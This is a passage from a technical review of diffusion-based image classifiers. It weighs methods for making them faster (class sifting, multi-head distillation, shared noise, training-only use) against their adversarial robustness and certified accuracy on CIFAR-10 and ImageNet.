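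The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The single-model paper tests attacks on classifiers with shared noise, but apparently only when they use all the noise levels. Its multi-head version shares noise automatically because it computes the predictions for all classes from one noisy input. The certification paper reports clean accuracy for eight levels, but its certified results on CIFAR-10 use 100 or 1,000. The warning therefore still applies to a classifier with few levels and shared noise.

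Attacking the eight-level version directly, with the gradient averaged over many fresh draws, would test it. Sharing also makes the gradient of the score difference less noisy, so a lower robust accuracy could partly reflect a better attack rather than a weaker classifier.

A smoothed classifier with fewer levels may certify a smaller radius, but its guarantee still holds.

### Dropping unlikely classes early

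Shared noise leaves the cost proportional to the number of classes. The certification paper's sift-and-refine algorithm addresses this in two stages:

1. At the first sifting level, compute the error for every class. Remove each class whose error exceeds the smallest one by more than a set threshold, then repeat with the remaining classes at the next sifting level.
2. Reset the totals, add up the errors of the surviving classes over a second set of levels, and choose the class with the smallest total.

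An easy picture loses most of its classes at once, while a difficult one keeps more of them and takes longer.

On ImageNet, this reduced the time for a certificate from about 3 million seconds to about 100,000 (28 hours), a thirtyfold reduction. The paper's introduction gives a factor of 1,000. The baseline of 3 million seconds already assumes 100 levels, but even counting the reduction from 1,000 levels to 100, the total is about 300-fold.

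DensePure takes 30 seconds per vote, and APNDC, the method Chen and colleagues propose, takes 100. They conclude that APNDC is more efficient because they assume 10,000 votes for DensePure, an estimated 300,000 seconds in total, and only 1,000 for APNDC.

Sifting gives an attacker another way to cause an error, because a true class that falls too far behind at a single early level is removed for good, even if its total error would have been the lowest. Removing a class abruptly also makes the classifier harder to attack by following gradients, so a standard attack could make it look more robust than it is. Smoothed certificates avoid both problems.

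They also tried removing classes on a fixed schedule. One schedule scored all 1,000 classes at two noise levels, the best 400 at three more, the best 80 at another twenty and the best 40 at the last twenty-five. This took 5,800 evaluations per picture instead of 50,000 and labelled 58.00% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy across sixteen schedules ranged from 54.10% to 59.18%, and the schedule with the most evaluations reached only 56.05%. They list the method among those that did not help. The schedule has to be chosen by hand, and every picture gets the same number of evaluations.

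### All classes in one pass

Multi-head diffusion removes the factor K by changing the network's last layer to predict the noise for every class at once. For CIFAR-10, the layer produces thirty channels instead of three. The number of evaluations falls tenfold, but by the timings above, classification becomes only about seven times faster.

Training such a network was harder than changing the layer. Trained in the usual way, it generated images as well as the original model did, with FIDs of 3.14 and 3.13, but classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Chen and colleagues traced the low accuracy to the network's internal features. An ordinary conditional network receives the class as an input and can extract different features for each label, but the multi-head network has to use one set of features for all labels. Its predictions for different classes were almost identical, and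 exaggerating the effect of the class label did not help.

The solution was distillation, which trains the multi-head network to copy an existing one. For each noisy training image, the original network predicts the noise under every class, including the wrong ones, and the multi-head network learns to match all the predictions. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, so it gives the network no target prediction for a cat image under the label "ship".

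The paper says the multi-head network preserves RDC's accuracy and robustness, but robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit is 4.4 percentage points lower with it. The certification paper does not use this approach because it requires training another diffusion model. Distillation would also require a lot of computation on ImageNet, because the original network would have to make a thousand predictions for each noisy training image.

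### Shortcuts that failed

Chen and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced sum over noise levels with Gauss quadrature, which uses points and weights chosen to integrate smooth functions more accurately. The change improved neither clean nor certified accuracy, which suggests that the spacing of the levels causes little of the error.

Sharing a noise draw across levels as well as classes did not help either. Averaging over levels works because draws at other levels offset an unlucky draw at one. If every level uses the same draw, the errors are correlated and no longer average out. In the example with 3,072 values, eight repetitions of one shared draw give the wrong class 16% of the time, compared with 0.2% for eight different draws.

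Faster image generators, such as consistency models, can produce a picture in very few steps, but this speed does not carry over easily to classification. The single-model paper suggested that they might reduce the number of noise levels. However, the certification paper observes that they determine a picture's class at high noise levels and mostly refine details below that. At low noise, their predictions for different classes are too similar to compare, and at high noise, the input is too degraded for accurate predictions.

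### Using the diffusion model only during training

A diffusion model can also help train an ordinary classifier and then be discarded. The classifier labels each picture in a single pass, so the diffusion model adds no computation at prediction time.

Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model to generate extra training pictures, and they use its internal activations to guide the classifier's features. During adversarial training, they feed the clean picture with some added noise to the frozen diffusion model and the attacked picture to the classifier. An extra loss term trains the classifier to produce features that match the diffusion model's.

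Their best CIFAR-10 network, which used 50 million generated images, reached 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% under AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The plain Diffusion Classifier scores far lower under that limit. RDC scores less than four points higher, and the doubts already described about its evaluation still apply. Feature matching contributed only 0.72 points of the 72.03%, and most of the robustness came from adversarial training and the generated images.

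The diffusion model's training still seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, replacing its features with those of a similar network trained to label noisy images lowered robust accuracy from 64.09% to 62.62%, slightly below the result without any feature matching.

Their approach also scales to full-size ImageNet, where one network reached 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but the approach provides no certificate. Under the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, which they did not train against, their best network scored 73.68%, a little below the plain Diffusion Classifier's score.

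### Newer and faster diffusion classifiers

Several later methods make the diffusion classifier itself faster. *Just Leaf It* (2024) arranges the classes in a hierarchy and prunes irrelevant branches before comparing individual classes. It reached 65.16% per-class accuracy in about the same time as the standard method, which reached 64.90%. Stronger pruning is faster but less accurate. *BiGain* (2026) reduces the number of image tokens the network processes, and also discards classes in stages according to their average error.

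*Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with noise optimised on a few labelled images. On ImageNet, with sixteen images per class, training and classification together took about 24% of the time needed to average over five random draws, and accuracy was 3.19 points higher. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier would also know this noise, so the defence could not rely on fresh random draws.

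*A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) claims the largest speedup. It reports classifying an ImageNet image 30,000 times faster than earlier diffusion-based classifiers, with accuracy ten points higher.

All these accuracy figures are for unaltered images, so they don't show how well the faster classifiers would withstand an attack. In the single-model paper, cutting the number of levels reduced robustness but hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. Yagoda and colleagues did attack their classifiers built on frozen diffusion features, but their evaluation had the problems already described.
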